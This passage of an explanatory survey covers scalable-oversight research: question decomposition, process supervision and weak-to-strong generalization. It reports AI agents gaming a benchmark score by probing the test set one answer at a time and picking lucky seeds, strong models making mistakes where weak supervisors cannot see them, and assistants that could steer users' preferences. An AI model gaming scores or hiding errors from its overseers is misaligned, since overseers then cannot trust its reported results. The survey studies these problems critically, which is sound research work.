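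The method had the same weakness as Ought's experiment. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for a character's hand, meaning for a dance, but the passage alone does not make this clear and the model reported a marriage proposal. A person checking the next level reads that summary and not the passage, so they can miss the mistake. Training on the higher levels was also disappointing, since a model trained only on the opening passages and one summary of their summaries did about as well as one trained on all levels.

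### Question splitting in NLP

NLP researchers had been splitting questions long before 2018. *Unsupervised Question Decomposition for Question Answering* (Perez, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) mentions SHRDLU and LUNAR, two programs from the early 1970s that translated questions into sequences of formal operations, and IBM's Watson, which broke some questions into simpler ones. A later system, DecompRC (2019), learned partly from questions that people had split and also used hand-written rules with more than 50 keywords.

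To do without such examples, Perez and colleagues collected millions of questions from the web and trained a model to split a hard question into two simpler ones. A second model answered these, and a third combined the answers. They tested this on HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Splitting the questions raised the F1 score, which measures how many words the system's answer shares with the correct one, from 77.0 to 80.1. On two harder versions of the test, the score rose by 10 and 11 points.

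Most of this benefit came from finding the sentences that contained the answers. The third model scored 80.2 when it received those sentences without the simpler questions. It scored 76.9, no better than without splitting, when it received the simpler questions without their answers.

Perez and colleagues cite the 2018 amplification paper once, for the general idea that a system's skill at easy questions can help with hard ones. They also thank Christiano for feedback, but their training method comes from machine translation and their stated aim is better question answering. The citation does not show whether amplification prompted the project or only resembled something NLP researchers were already trying to do.

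Larger language models made it unnecessary to train a separate model for splitting questions. *A Communication Theory Perspective on Prompting Engineering Methods for Large Language Models* (2023) describes this as a shift within NLP from trained question splitters to prompts. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), a model breaks a problem into easier ones and solves them in order, using each answer for the next, with the goal of solving problems harder than the examples in the prompt. In *Decomposed Prompting* (2022), one prompted model passes sub-tasks to others, each with its own prompt and examples, much as a program calls functions from a library. A sub-task that is still too hard can be split again. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models* (2023) regards this flexibility as the main difference from least-to-most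 prompting.

These methods resemble the first three steps of amplification, but a model replaces the person and no training follows. The resemblance is not evidence that they came from amplification, because Watson and DecompRC could equally well have led to them.

### One question, two uses

An example from Perez and colleagues shows how the same split can serve either purpose. The question is "Who is older, Annie Morton or Terry Richardson?" Their system splits it into who Annie Morton is and when Terry Richardson was born. For the first, it finds an American model born on October 8, 1970. For the second, it finds Kenton Terry Richardson, an English footballer born on July 26, 1999. From these two results, it concludes that Annie Morton is older.

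A person who has heard of neither could not check this answer on its own, but the two sentences would help. They may wonder why anyone would compare a model with a young footballer, and ask an assistant whether there is another Terry Richardson. There is a fashion photographer of that name, born in 1965. If the question is about him, the right answer is Terry Richardson. In amplification, the language model would then learn from the corrected answer, and the person could rely on it for this kind of question when working on a harder one. A suitable experiment would measure whether people catch more wrong answers when they can see the parts.

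On the benchmark, the system finds the same two sentences, combines them and returns "Annie Morton". A program scores this against the answer key, and nobody needs to read the sentence about the footballer. Splitting questions is worthwhile because it raises the average score over thousands of questions by about three points. If the system had found a different Terry Richardson, born in 1950, it would have answered "Terry Richardson" and been marked correct despite using the wrong man's birth date. A person checking the parts could have noticed that mistake too.

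Perez and colleagues write that the intermediate answers make the system easier to interpret, but they did not test whether the answers help anyone find mistakes.

### Models that call themselves

Recent systems take the splitting further. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), a long input is stored in a programming environment outside the model. The model writes code to look at parts of the input and calls language models to work on them. This is meant for inputs that are too long for a model to take in at once, or so long that its accuracy drops. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), GPT-5-mini with recursive calls beat GPT-5 without them on difficult long-input tests, at a lower cost per question. *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems* (2026) reports that the method did well on OOLONG, another long-input test, with inputs of a million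 tokens, while models that read everything in one pass did much worse.

Christiano and colleagues had suggested something similar for people. Someone who cannot read a hundred-page design document could ask about smaller and smaller parts of it, until each question depended on a single fact. They wanted to get around the limits of human attention, whereas the newer systems address the limits of a model's input. *Recursive Language Models* compares its method with other techniques for long inputs and with earlier systems in which models call models, such as ViperGPT and THREAD. This earlier work is enough to explain the design, so it is unclear whether amplification influenced it.

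There is also a theoretical argument for recursion. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that every problem a computer can solve can be split recursively, and that splitting can exponentially reduce the text a model must have in view. If each call opens two more, ten levels reach 1,024 small problems, but the model works on only one at a time. The theorem concerns computation, so it does not settle whether real tasks can be split into pieces a person could understand, or whether a person could tell if the split was sensible.

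*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how to train models to open a separate context for a smaller problem, solve it there and return only the answer. This saves space in the main context, but a supervisor would also need to see the work done in the separate one.

### Grading each step

Process supervision gives feedback on each step of a model's reasoning. The safety argument for it comes largely from *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (Ought, 2022), which contrasts two ways to train a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns and does whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser learns to imitate decisions that look good in advance to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to examine them thoroughly. Ought prefers the process-based approach because it works for tasks such as long-range forecasting, where nobody can wait for the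 outcome, and because it gives the system less opportunity to game a measure of success. Ought based its AI research assistant, Elicit, on the same principle.

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind then compared the two kinds of feedback on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). The team included Geoffrey Irving, who had co-written the debate proposal. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, when it was right, how often people found a mistake in the reasoning. In each row of the table, the model wrote 96 solutions per problem, and one was chosen by a vote or a reward model. Figures are percentages.

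| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong answers | Faulty reasoning among right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5 | 19.8 |
| Full human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3 | 11.4 |
| Final answers | Reward model trained on final answers | 16.6 | 12.4 |
| Full human solutions | Reward model trained on final answers | 14.8 | 4.4 |
| Full human solutions | Reward model trained on human step labels | 14.1 | 3.5 |

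The two kinds of feedback led to similar numbers of wrong answers but very different amounts of faulty reasoning. In one problem, a man goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly calculated that he uses 6 masks a day, then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", but still gave the right total of 12 for two days. The figures for faulty reasoning are imprecise because the two raters often disagreed.

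A reward model trained only on final answers agreed more often with people's labels of individual reasoning steps (85%) than with the labels it had learned from (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that this is particular to mathematics, where bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer. In other domains, bad reasoning might be rewarded, for example if manipulating users makes them report greater satisfaction.

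Uesato and colleagues name amplification and debate as ways to help people understand more reasoning steps, since people can only judge steps they understand. They report faulty reasoning separately because, for safety, they care most about errors that an easy check of the answer would miss.

For *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI collected far more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a harder benchmark. The researchers trained a reward model to estimate the probability that each step was correct, then multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. A solution with ten steps at 98% each scores 0.82. If one of those steps drops to 30%, the score falls to 0.25.

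With this reward model choosing among many solutions, GPT-4 solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it solved 72.9%, compared with 63.8% with a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% with a majority vote. Because the two reward models had different training data, Lightman and colleagues also ran a fairer comparison on smaller models, using the large step-trained model in place of human labelers, and feedback on steps again gave better results. They think Uesato and colleagues found no such advantage in final-answer accuracy because that study had too few step labels.

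Lightman and colleagues cite Ought's post and the DeepMind paper, but not the 2018 amplification paper. They begin with the need for more reliable reasoning and return to safety in the discussion. Safer methods sometimes make a model perform worse, an effect known as an alignment tax. They argue that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax" because it also improves performance. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* adds the qualification that this holds at least in mathematics.

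*Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, objects that the experiments concern capability and connect to safety only by analogy. The objection is largely fair. Unlike Uesato and colleagues, Lightman and colleagues scored the chosen solutions only by their final answers. They also gave the labelers the correct final answers and mostly showed them solutions already known to be wrong. People overseeing work beyond their own ability would not have that information. The study shows that detailed human feedback can train a better reward model, but not that people could provide such feedback on problems they cannot solve.

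### Step labels without people

Labeling hundreds of thousands of steps by hand is expensive, so researchers looked for automatic methods. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a common one, Monte Carlo estimation. A model writes several continuations from each step of a solution, and the step's score is the share of continuations that reach the right final answer. If six of eight continuations succeed, the step scores 0.75.

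This still produces a score for every step, but the score no longer depends on whether a person would approve of the reasoning. A wrong step can score well if the model usually recovers from it, and a sound step can score badly if the model cannot finish the argument. Uesato and colleagues had already pointed out that grading individual steps can be outcome-based if the grades only reflect results. The method also needs an answer key, so it does not help with long-range forecasts and other tasks for which Ought had recommended process supervision.

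By 2026, process rewards had spread well beyond school mathematics. *BioPRM* (2026) uses them to check laboratory protocols in biology and mentions similar work in science and medicine. *PRO-Step* (2026) applies them to systems that look up documents while reasoning, where each step must be logical and supported by the text. It traces the approach to the mathematical results of Lightman and colleagues. *VeriGate* (2026) presents process supervision as a remedy for sparse rewards, where a single verdict at the end gives little information about which steps were good. This is a practical training problem that arises whether or not a person can judge the final answer.

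Process rewards also have well-known weaknesses. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-grading models usually fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH, and do worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. *VeriGate* warns that a model trained on step scores can learn to exploit the grader's errors without reasoning any better. Process supervision was supposed to reduce this kind of gaming, but Ought's argument relied on a person examining each step, whereas these systems rely on a model's prediction of whether the step is good.

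*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends verifiable rewards, which usually check only the final result, to individual steps. It uses a program instead of a learned grader to test whether each step has the required form. This is harder to game, but it works only for steps that a program can check.

The older idea survives in safety research under another name. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces it to Ought and Christiano, and notes in a 2025 update that people now also call it MONA, short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". A supervisor approves or rejects each action after considering its likely long-term effects, and the model receives no reward for what happens later. Uesato and colleagues had illustrated why this might matter with an AI assistant that talks to the same users repeatedly. If its reward is their total satisfaction over time, it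 can gain by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. Rewarding it only for how people rate each action removes that incentive.

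## What did researchers do with weak-to-strong generalization?

Weak-to-strong generalization relies on a strong model to do better than the labels it learns from, which come from a weaker supervisor. Unlike debate and amplification, it does not try to improve the supervisor's judgment. OpenAI researchers proposed it as part of their work on superalignment, the company's name for aligning AI systems much more capable than people. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) turned the idea into a simple experiment with a single measure of success. Other researchers soon used both to study deception, to save money on training and to prove theorems about learning from wrong labels. In 2026, Anthropic used them to test whether AI agents could do research.

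### A small model in place of a person

Burns and colleagues imagined a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of complicated code, which people could not rate reliably. Earlier researchers had studied this problem through theory and toy examples, or had run experiments in which people supervised the models available at the time. Burns and colleagues wanted an experiment with a real gap in ability between supervisor and model, so they had a small model supervise a large one.

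The large model might learn to copy its supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, but it has already learned a great deal from pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text. A model that can write complicated code has probably also learned what it means for code to follow instructions. In that case, the supervisor's labels only have to indicate which of the model's existing abilities the developers want it to use, rather than teach it the task.

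Each experiment consists of three training runs:

1. The researchers train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak supervisor, and its result on a test is the weak score. It then labels a new set of examples and makes some mistakes.
2. They train a large model on these flawed labels. Its result is the weak-to-strong score.
3. They train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its result is the strong ceiling, an estimate of what the large model can do with good supervision.

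The performance gap recovered (PGR) compares the three results:

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small supervisor model scores 60%, the large student model scores 70% after training on the supervisor's labels, and the ceiling is 80%. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 0 means that the student does only as well as its supervisor, a PGR of 1 means that the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones, and a negative PGR means that the student does worse than its supervisor.

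The first and third runs need correct labels, which nobody would have for a task beyond human ability. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development. To limit the effect of these checks, they left GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of development.

### Language tasks, chess and chat

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest had used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Burns and colleagues tested them on three kinds of task. The first was a set of 22 standard NLP benchmarks on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment. The researchers turned every benchmark into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a proposed answer to a science question is right, so guessing would score 50%. The second was finding the best move in a chess puzzle. The third was predicting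 which of two ChatGPT responses a person would prefer, which is the reward modeling step of RLHF.

| Task | PGR with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 NLP benchmarks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Confidence loss |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0% with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some pairs of similar size | Bootstrapping |
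| Reward modeling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | Extra training on unlabeled conversations |

Students did better than their supervisors in nearly every case. On the NLP benchmarks, PGR also rose with the size of the student, which is encouraging for a method meant for very large gaps between supervisor and student. On chess, PGR fell as students got larger, and some large models that learned from a very weak supervisor played worse than the same models without any training on puzzles.

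Reward modeling is the task closest to real alignment work, and it gave the poorest results. Burns and colleagues took this as evidence that RLHF will probably scale badly to superhuman models without further work. They did not train an assistant with these reward models, so they could not tell whether it would learn to exploit the reward models' errors.

In bootstrapping, the small model labels examples for a slightly larger one, which then labels examples for the next. On chess, this worked much better than one large step, but it helped little on the NLP benchmarks and not at all on reward modeling. For reward modeling, the researchers first trained the student on the conversations without labels showing which responses people preferred. This raised PGR by about 10 to 20 points.

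### Letting the student disagree

With enough training, a student will reproduce its supervisor's labels exactly, including the mistakes, and its PGR will fall to zero. Burns and colleagues saw the beginnings of this in students much more capable than their supervisors, which often improved at first and then got worse. Stopping training at the best point would have added about 15 points to PGR on the NLP benchmarks, but finding that point requires correct labels.

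The confidence loss is an attempt to prevent such copying. Ordinary training moves the student's prediction towards the weak label. With the confidence loss, the target is a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × weak label + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" or 0 for "no", and its weight is α. During the first fifth of training, α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. Suppose α has reached 0.75, the supervisor gives a proposed answer a 30% chance of being right, and one of the largest students gives it 90%. The student's own answer is "yes", so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.825. Training on the supervisor's label alone would have pulled the student towards 30%.

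With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the NLP benchmarks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The paper's introduction gives a higher starting point, about half of the gap, for a supervisor at the level of GPT-2. The method slightly reduced the performance of smaller students. It also depends on knowing roughly how many answers should be "yes", because the researchers set the cut-off so that half of each batch fell on each side. It therefore suits tasks with a few fixed categories, not open-ended writing.

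### Two differences from the real problem

Burns and colleagues name two main ways their experiment differs from supervising a superhuman system. The first is how easily the model can imitate its supervisor. Future models will have learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so they will probably be very good at predicting what people think. If people label its training data, such a model could learn to give the answer a human rater would give, even where it could have given a better one. The large models in the experiment had no comparable training in predicting small models, and larger students copied their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller ones did.

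To see how much this matters, the researchers made the supervisor trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's verdict and asked the student for its own. The average PGR was 0.002 with plain training and 0.046 with the confidence loss, compared with around 0.2 and 0.8 on the original tasks. This is an extreme case, but human supervision of a model trained on human writing may be closer to it than the main experiment was, so the high PGR on the NLP benchmarks may not carry over.

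The second disanalogy is that pretraining had probably already exposed the models to the tasks. People discuss simple science questions online, so GPT-4's training text must contain many like those in the benchmarks. No human text demonstrates superhuman abilities, and these might be harder to draw out of a model that acquired them in another way. Burns and colleagues offer one piece of evidence against this worry. They used AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise a model that had learned from images without labels, and the student did considerably better than AlexNet.

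### An experiment that anyone could repeat

The original paper lists several practical advantages of the design. It works with any two models of different ability, so researchers do not need the most advanced ones. Experiments are fast because they need no human participants. The design also works for any task that can be scored. Success would be useful immediately, because developers could align today's models with less human effort.

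OpenAI published its code, and the benchmarks were familiar to NLP groups. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) built their experiments on that code with its default settings and ran them all on one machine with eight graphics processors.

The same features made it easy to use the design for other purposes. Multi-agent debate usually has no weaker judge, but later weak-to-strong studies still have a weak supervisor, and only the reason for using it may differ. In the original problem, people must rely on weak supervision because nothing better exists, whereas a company may have better supervision available and choose the weak kind to save money.

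Burns and colleagues foresaw this risk. They thought superalignment work should prove useful with current models, and that it would be a bad sign if it never did. But they warned that alignment research commonly fails by prioritizing immediate usefulness over resemblance to the future problem.

### Could the student mislead its supervisor?

Some follow-up studies continued to work on the original problem. In *Super(ficial)-Alignment*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) worried that a strong model might behave well where its supervisor could notice a mistake and badly where the supervisor could not. A high average score would not reveal this. The OpenAI plan had set the possibility aside by assuming that pretrained models have no long-term goals and so will not start out deceptive.

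In their experiments, small, weak models taught larger, stronger ones to prefer harmless responses. In some runs, a second goal conflicted with this one, for instance because part of the training data rewarded helpfulness. The strong model then got some questions about harmlessness wrong that it would otherwise have got right. The deception score is the share of these new mistakes that fall on questions where the strong model, when trained on correct labels, gives the right response at least 75% probability, but the weak model, trained the same way, does not. If the second goal causes 100 new mistakes and 30 of them are on such questions, the score is 0.3.

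With reward models, nearly all scores were around or above 0.2, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest version of GPT-2. The score rose as the gap in ability widened. Bootstrapping through a model of intermediate size lowered the score, but not enough to solve the problem. Training only on labels the supervisor had got right with high confidence did not help.

"Deception" is a strong word for this result. The score measures where the model makes mistakes, not why. Random mistakes would also produce a positive score, of about 0.2 if a fifth of all questions lay in the critical area. That area grows as the strong model improves, so the score from random mistakes would grow too. Yang, Shen and colleagues checked this for one supervisor and found that the score grew faster than the area, so chance alone probably does not explain the trend. The cause may still be simple, because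 the supervisor's labels are least reliable on questions it does not know, and so do the least there to hold the student to the first goal. Whatever the cause, the mistakes are bad for the supervisor because it cannot see them.

Lang and colleagues also begin with superhuman models, but focus on getting better results from weak labels. They first train the strong model to estimate how likely it is to answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 80%, the model learns from its own answer. Otherwise it learns from the weak label, which the researchers adjust slightly towards the labels of similar questions. The table shows PGR in percent on a science test (SciQ) and two reading tests (BoolQ and CosmosQA), with Qwen-14B as the student.

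| Supervisor and method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, plain training | 46.0 | 3.9 | 21.4 |
| GPT-2, confidence loss | 61.0 | −10.8 | 27.5 |
| GPT-2, selective method | 64.8 | 14.9 | 35.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B, plain training | 44.8 | 17.6 | 21.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B, confidence loss | 59.4 | 32.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen-1.8B, selective method | 70.8 | 40.7 | 44.6 |

The selective method did best throughout. The confidence loss was less reliable than it had appeared in OpenAI's results. With GPT-2 as the supervisor on BoolQ, the student trained with this loss scored 62.2%, below GPT-2's own 64.9%.

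To learn when it can trust its own answers, the strong model needs other questions whose answers the researchers know. Lang and colleagues found that this skill carried over to new subjects and harder questions, as it would have to for tasks beyond human ability. Another limitation is that the model estimates only its competence. As it becomes able to answer more questions, its supervisor's labels count for less, and a developer would need some other reason to believe that it answers honestly.

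*Trust Functions* (2026) likewise opens with the problem of people who can no longer supervise reliably. Its method uses a weak model's internal activity to predict which of that model's labels are correct, then trains the student on those labels. On tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, training on the filtered labels worked as well as training on correct ones, and sometimes better. The technique is hard to apply to the original problem because developers can't read a human supervisor's internal activity in the same way.

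### Better and cheaper reasoning

Other researchers wanted better results from models they already had. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (Yang, Ma and Liu, 2024) begins with the difficulty of supervising models that surpass people, then turns to improving a model's mathematics. It sorts training methods by the resources they require. Weak-to-strong learning is the case in which developers have neither correct answers nor a stronger model to learn from. This shortage of data can arise long before any model becomes superhuman. The paper appeared in the *Findings* of EMNLP, an NLP conference.

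Their method has two stages. In the first stage, a small model writes solutions to a set of problems. The strong model, Llama 2 70B, sees four of these solutions as examples and then writes its own. The researchers keep the problems on which both models reach the same final answer and train the strong model on those solutions. In the second stage, the strong model answers each problem several times. If its most common answer appears often enough, the researchers treat it as correct and train the model to prefer solutions that reach this answer over those that do not.

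The table shows results on GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, with the small model Gemma 2B as the supervisor.

| Model and training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Supervisor alone | 25.2% |
| Strong model trained on all of the supervisor's solutions | 29.0% |
| Strong model shown four of those solutions, without training | 56.5% |
| Strong model after the first stage, best version | 60.1% |
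| Strong model after the second stage | 64.5% |

Most of the method's large improvement over plain training came from showing the strong model four examples, which might have contained errors. The model could already solve these problems, and training on everything the supervisor wrote had suppressed that ability. On MATH, a harder dataset, plain training left the strong model at 10.0%, below its supervisor's 11.6%.

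With the newer Llama 3 70B, examples in the prompt were enough to bring out most of the model's ability on both sets, so Yang, Ma and Liu switched to OlympicArena, a much harder test. There the full method scored 15.7% and plain training 12.5%, a difference of ten questions out of 313.

*Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (Yuan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses weak teachers mainly to reduce costs. Developers usually improve a model's reasoning through reinforcement learning or with worked solutions from a stronger model, and both are expensive. Yuan and colleagues instead trained large models on long solutions from much smaller ones. They measured success with "reasoning gap recovered", which has the same formula as PGR but uses the same student's score after reinforcement learning as the ceiling. It therefore measures how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning the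 cheaper method can provide.

The paper's headline figure of 94% comes from a student with 7 billion parameters and a teacher with 1.5 billion. On MATH, the teacher scored 59.0%, the student reached 79.0%, and reinforcement learning brought the student to 80.2%. The figure is the share of the gap between the teacher's score and the reinforcement learning score that the student closed: (79.0 − 59.0) / (80.2 − 59.0) = 0.94. Yuan and colleagues got this result by keeping only the teacher's solutions with correct final answers, which requires an answer key. When they used all the solutions, the student scored 71.2% and the figure fell to 58%. Even so, the unfiltered solutions raised the student's score by 11 points, from 60.2% before any training, which was already slightly above the teacher's.

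Solutions with wrong final answers also helped, and a student trained only on those reached 70.2%. Yuan and colleagues concluded that a teacher's habit of reasoning step by step matters more than its accuracy. Training on filtered solutions took one twenty-fifth as long as reinforcement learning and gave slightly better average results. The small teachers had already been trained with reinforcement learning, so the approach moves part of that computation to a smaller model.

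Yuan and colleagues mention superalignment and hope their work will lead to "scalable oversight that enables strong reasoning capabilities to be widely attainable". The phrase "scalable oversight" used to refer to checking work that people cannot judge, but here it means a cheap way of giving more people access to capable models.

By 2026, some researchers were treating weak-to-strong generalization mainly as a way to transfer skills between models. *Allspark* (2026) distinguishes several versions of this. One common approach transfers the change that training made to a small model, rather than the small model's complete behavior. If training makes the small model twice as likely to choose a certain word at some point in a solution, a developer can raise a large model's probability for that word in a similar way, without training the large model. This is useful even when people can judge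 the result, because training the small model takes less compute.

### Older work on unreliable labels

Researchers studied learning from imperfect labels long before superalignment. Burns and colleagues described their problem as a special case of weak supervision and expected many methods from neighboring fields to carry over. Their confidence loss is closely related to a 2004 technique for partly labeled data and resembles a 2014 method for handling noisy labels.

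| Field | Source of the labels | Usual purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervision | Rules of thumb and other unreliable sources | Training without labeling everything by hand |
| Noisy labels | Data in which some labels are wrong | Good accuracy despite the mistakes |
| Distillation | A teacher model, usually more capable than the student | A smaller or cheaper model |
| Weak-to-strong generalization, as first proposed | A small model that stands in for a person | Alignment of systems beyond human judgment |

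Unlike in most of this work, the student in the original experiment is far more capable than its teacher, and the teacher's mistakes are systematic. Suppose 30% of the labels are wrong. If the mistakes are random, the right label is still the most common one among similar questions, and a student that learns the general pattern can be right almost every time. But if the teacher always fails on one kind of question, and that kind makes up 30% of the data, the labels for those questions are consistently wrong, and the student can do better on them only by using something it learned earlier.

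Burns and colleagues confirmed that the kind of error matters by creating sets of labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. Student models easily overcame random mistakes but had much more trouble with mistakes that were simple to predict. The team also tried a standard remedy for noisy labels, but it brought no improvement. They pointed out that researchers can get excellent results by choosing errors that students easily overcome, but that the errors that matter are the ones people would make.

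Theorists asked how a student can surpass its teacher. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study the role of pretraining in a simplified model. Each example is a list of *d* numbers, and the right answer depends on only one direction in this *d*-dimensional space, called *v*\*. The supervisor uses a somewhat different direction, and the student has to find *v*\* from the supervisor's labels.

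A student that starts in a random direction has almost no overlap with *v*\*. The overlap is on the order of 1/√*d*, or about 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions. For the hard tasks in this model, that is too little for training to build on, even with correct labels. Pretraining can place the student much closer. Yao and colleagues prove that, within a certain region around *v*\*, the pull of training towards the right direction is at least

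μ*r*² − φ*r*,

where *r* is the student's distance from *v*\*, μ measures how strongly correct labels would pull, and φ limits the effect of the supervisor's bias. This quantity is positive as long as *r* is greater than φ/μ. The student therefore improves until it comes within roughly that distance and then stalls, and a more biased supervisor makes it stall earlier.

The proof covers only students that start very close to the right direction, within 0.6 to 6.1 degrees in the cases Yao and colleagues worked out, but in simulations the effect extended to about 50 degrees. They also tested hundreds of versions of the Pythia and OLMo language models, saved at different points during pretraining. Only the later versions surpassed their weak supervisors, and the shift was fairly abrupt. Other theorists have found settings in which a student can surpass its teacher without pretraining, so the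 result does not establish that pretraining is always necessary.

The finding supports the original oversight concern about pretraining. Weak labels work when the model has already learned most of what it needs, and it is unclear whether they would also work for abilities that no person has. Yao and colleagues introduce their paper with superalignment, but their theorem applies to any two models and any source of biased labels.

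The older and newer fields have since begun to merge. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a paper on choosing a weak supervisor, cites recent weak-to-strong theory from ICML and NeurIPS alongside earlier research on weak supervision. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) has both "distillation" and "scalable oversight" in its subtitle.

### Nine AI agents and a score

OpenAI's 2023 plan was to align a model that could do alignment research, then have it work out how to align more capable systems. Weak-to-strong training was one proposed way to align that first model. In April 2026, Anthropic reversed the order by giving AI agents the problem of weak-to-strong training to work on. Jan Leike and Jan Hendrik Kirchner worked on both the 2023 weak-to-strong paper and the Anthropic project.

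In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion. The main task was to decide which of two chat responses is better. Two researchers first spent seven days adjusting four published methods and reached a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.23. Nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem, each with its own workspace and a vaguely worded research direction, and they shared results and code. After another five days, a combined 800 hours of work, the best method had a PGR of 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

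The comparison somewhat favored the agents. The people adjusted existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and build on the code the people had written. The agents could also have their predictions scored an unlimited number of times. But their success did not depend entirely on human guidance, since they still reached almost three times the human score without being given separate research directions, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026).

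Many of the agents' ideas resemble earlier work on noisy labels. One method, with a PGR of 0.78, estimates when the weak supervisor is likely to be wrong and combines its label with the strong model's own preference. Suppose the strong model gives response A an 80% chance of being better, but the supervisor picks B, and the supervisor is right 60% of the time on such questions. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is better is

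(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 73%.

The student learns from this corrected figure. The method then uses the improved student to estimate the supervisor's errors again and repeats the process.

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem:

- On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak supervisor.
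- On coding tasks, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked.
- Some agents trained a model from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score and used it to train the next.
- Some changed their answer to a single question and submitted again. If the score rose, the new answer was right. They did this for the questions they were least sure about.

Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the team tried to block the earlier ones. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Even so, the 0.97 probably overstates how well the method would do on new data, because the agents could check their progress on the test set as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the test set had in effect become part of development.

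The results on other tasks are better evidence. The best method reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, where it still did twice as well as the human baseline. The second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on coding. The researchers could adjust the settings for each new task but could not change the methods themselves.

Wen and colleagues also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with the systems Anthropic uses to train its products. It improved the result by 0.5 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Anthropic's two accounts differ on which method this was. The company's announcement calls it the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats this. The technical report identifies it as the method based on Bayes' rule, which had a PGR of 0.78. If the technical report is right, Anthropic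 has not reported a production test of the method that scored 0.97.

The researchers traced the failure to the strong model's preferences, which were too weak to correct the supervisor's labels. They asked the model only for a one-word choice between A and B, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better. This explanation fits the 2023 paper's premise, since weak supervision can bring out only what the model has already learned and the method can elicit.

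Anthropic says it chose the problem because it was "unusually well-suited to automation", with one objective score that agents could try to raise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026) reported on agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 that train models to be less deceptive, less prone to flattery and harder to trick into breaking their rules. Benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a fix has worked, so people don't have to judge each result, but the agents can only work on failures that researchers already know how to measure.

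## Do the success measures used in NLP show that oversight works?

Anthropic's agents could raise their performance gap recovered (PGR) score without improving supervision, by changing one answer at a time and checking how the score changed. The other main measures can also give good results when supervision is poor.

| Measure | What it records | When it can be high without effective oversight |
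|---|---|---|
| Answer accuracy | How often the system's final answer is right | The system is capable and honest, and nobody checks it |
| Judge accuracy | How often the judge's verdict is right | The judge believes an adviser that happens to be honest |
| Performance gap recovered | How much of its ability a strong model shows after training on weak labels | The strong model already knows the answers and does not hide them |
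| Agent score difference | How much more a judge believes a system arguing for the truth than one arguing for a falsehood | The liars in the test are less skilled than a real one would be |
| Win rate in oversight games | How often a weaker model is likely to beat a stronger one that tries to deceive it | The stronger model plays badly, or guessing is enough to win |

### One hundred questions

Suppose a judge and a strong model answer the same 100 questions, each with two possible answers. The judge gets 60 right and the model 90. Researchers then try two procedures. In one, several copies of the strong model discuss each question and agree on an answer, and they get 93 right. In the other, two copies argue for opposite answers and the judge decides between them, getting 75 right.

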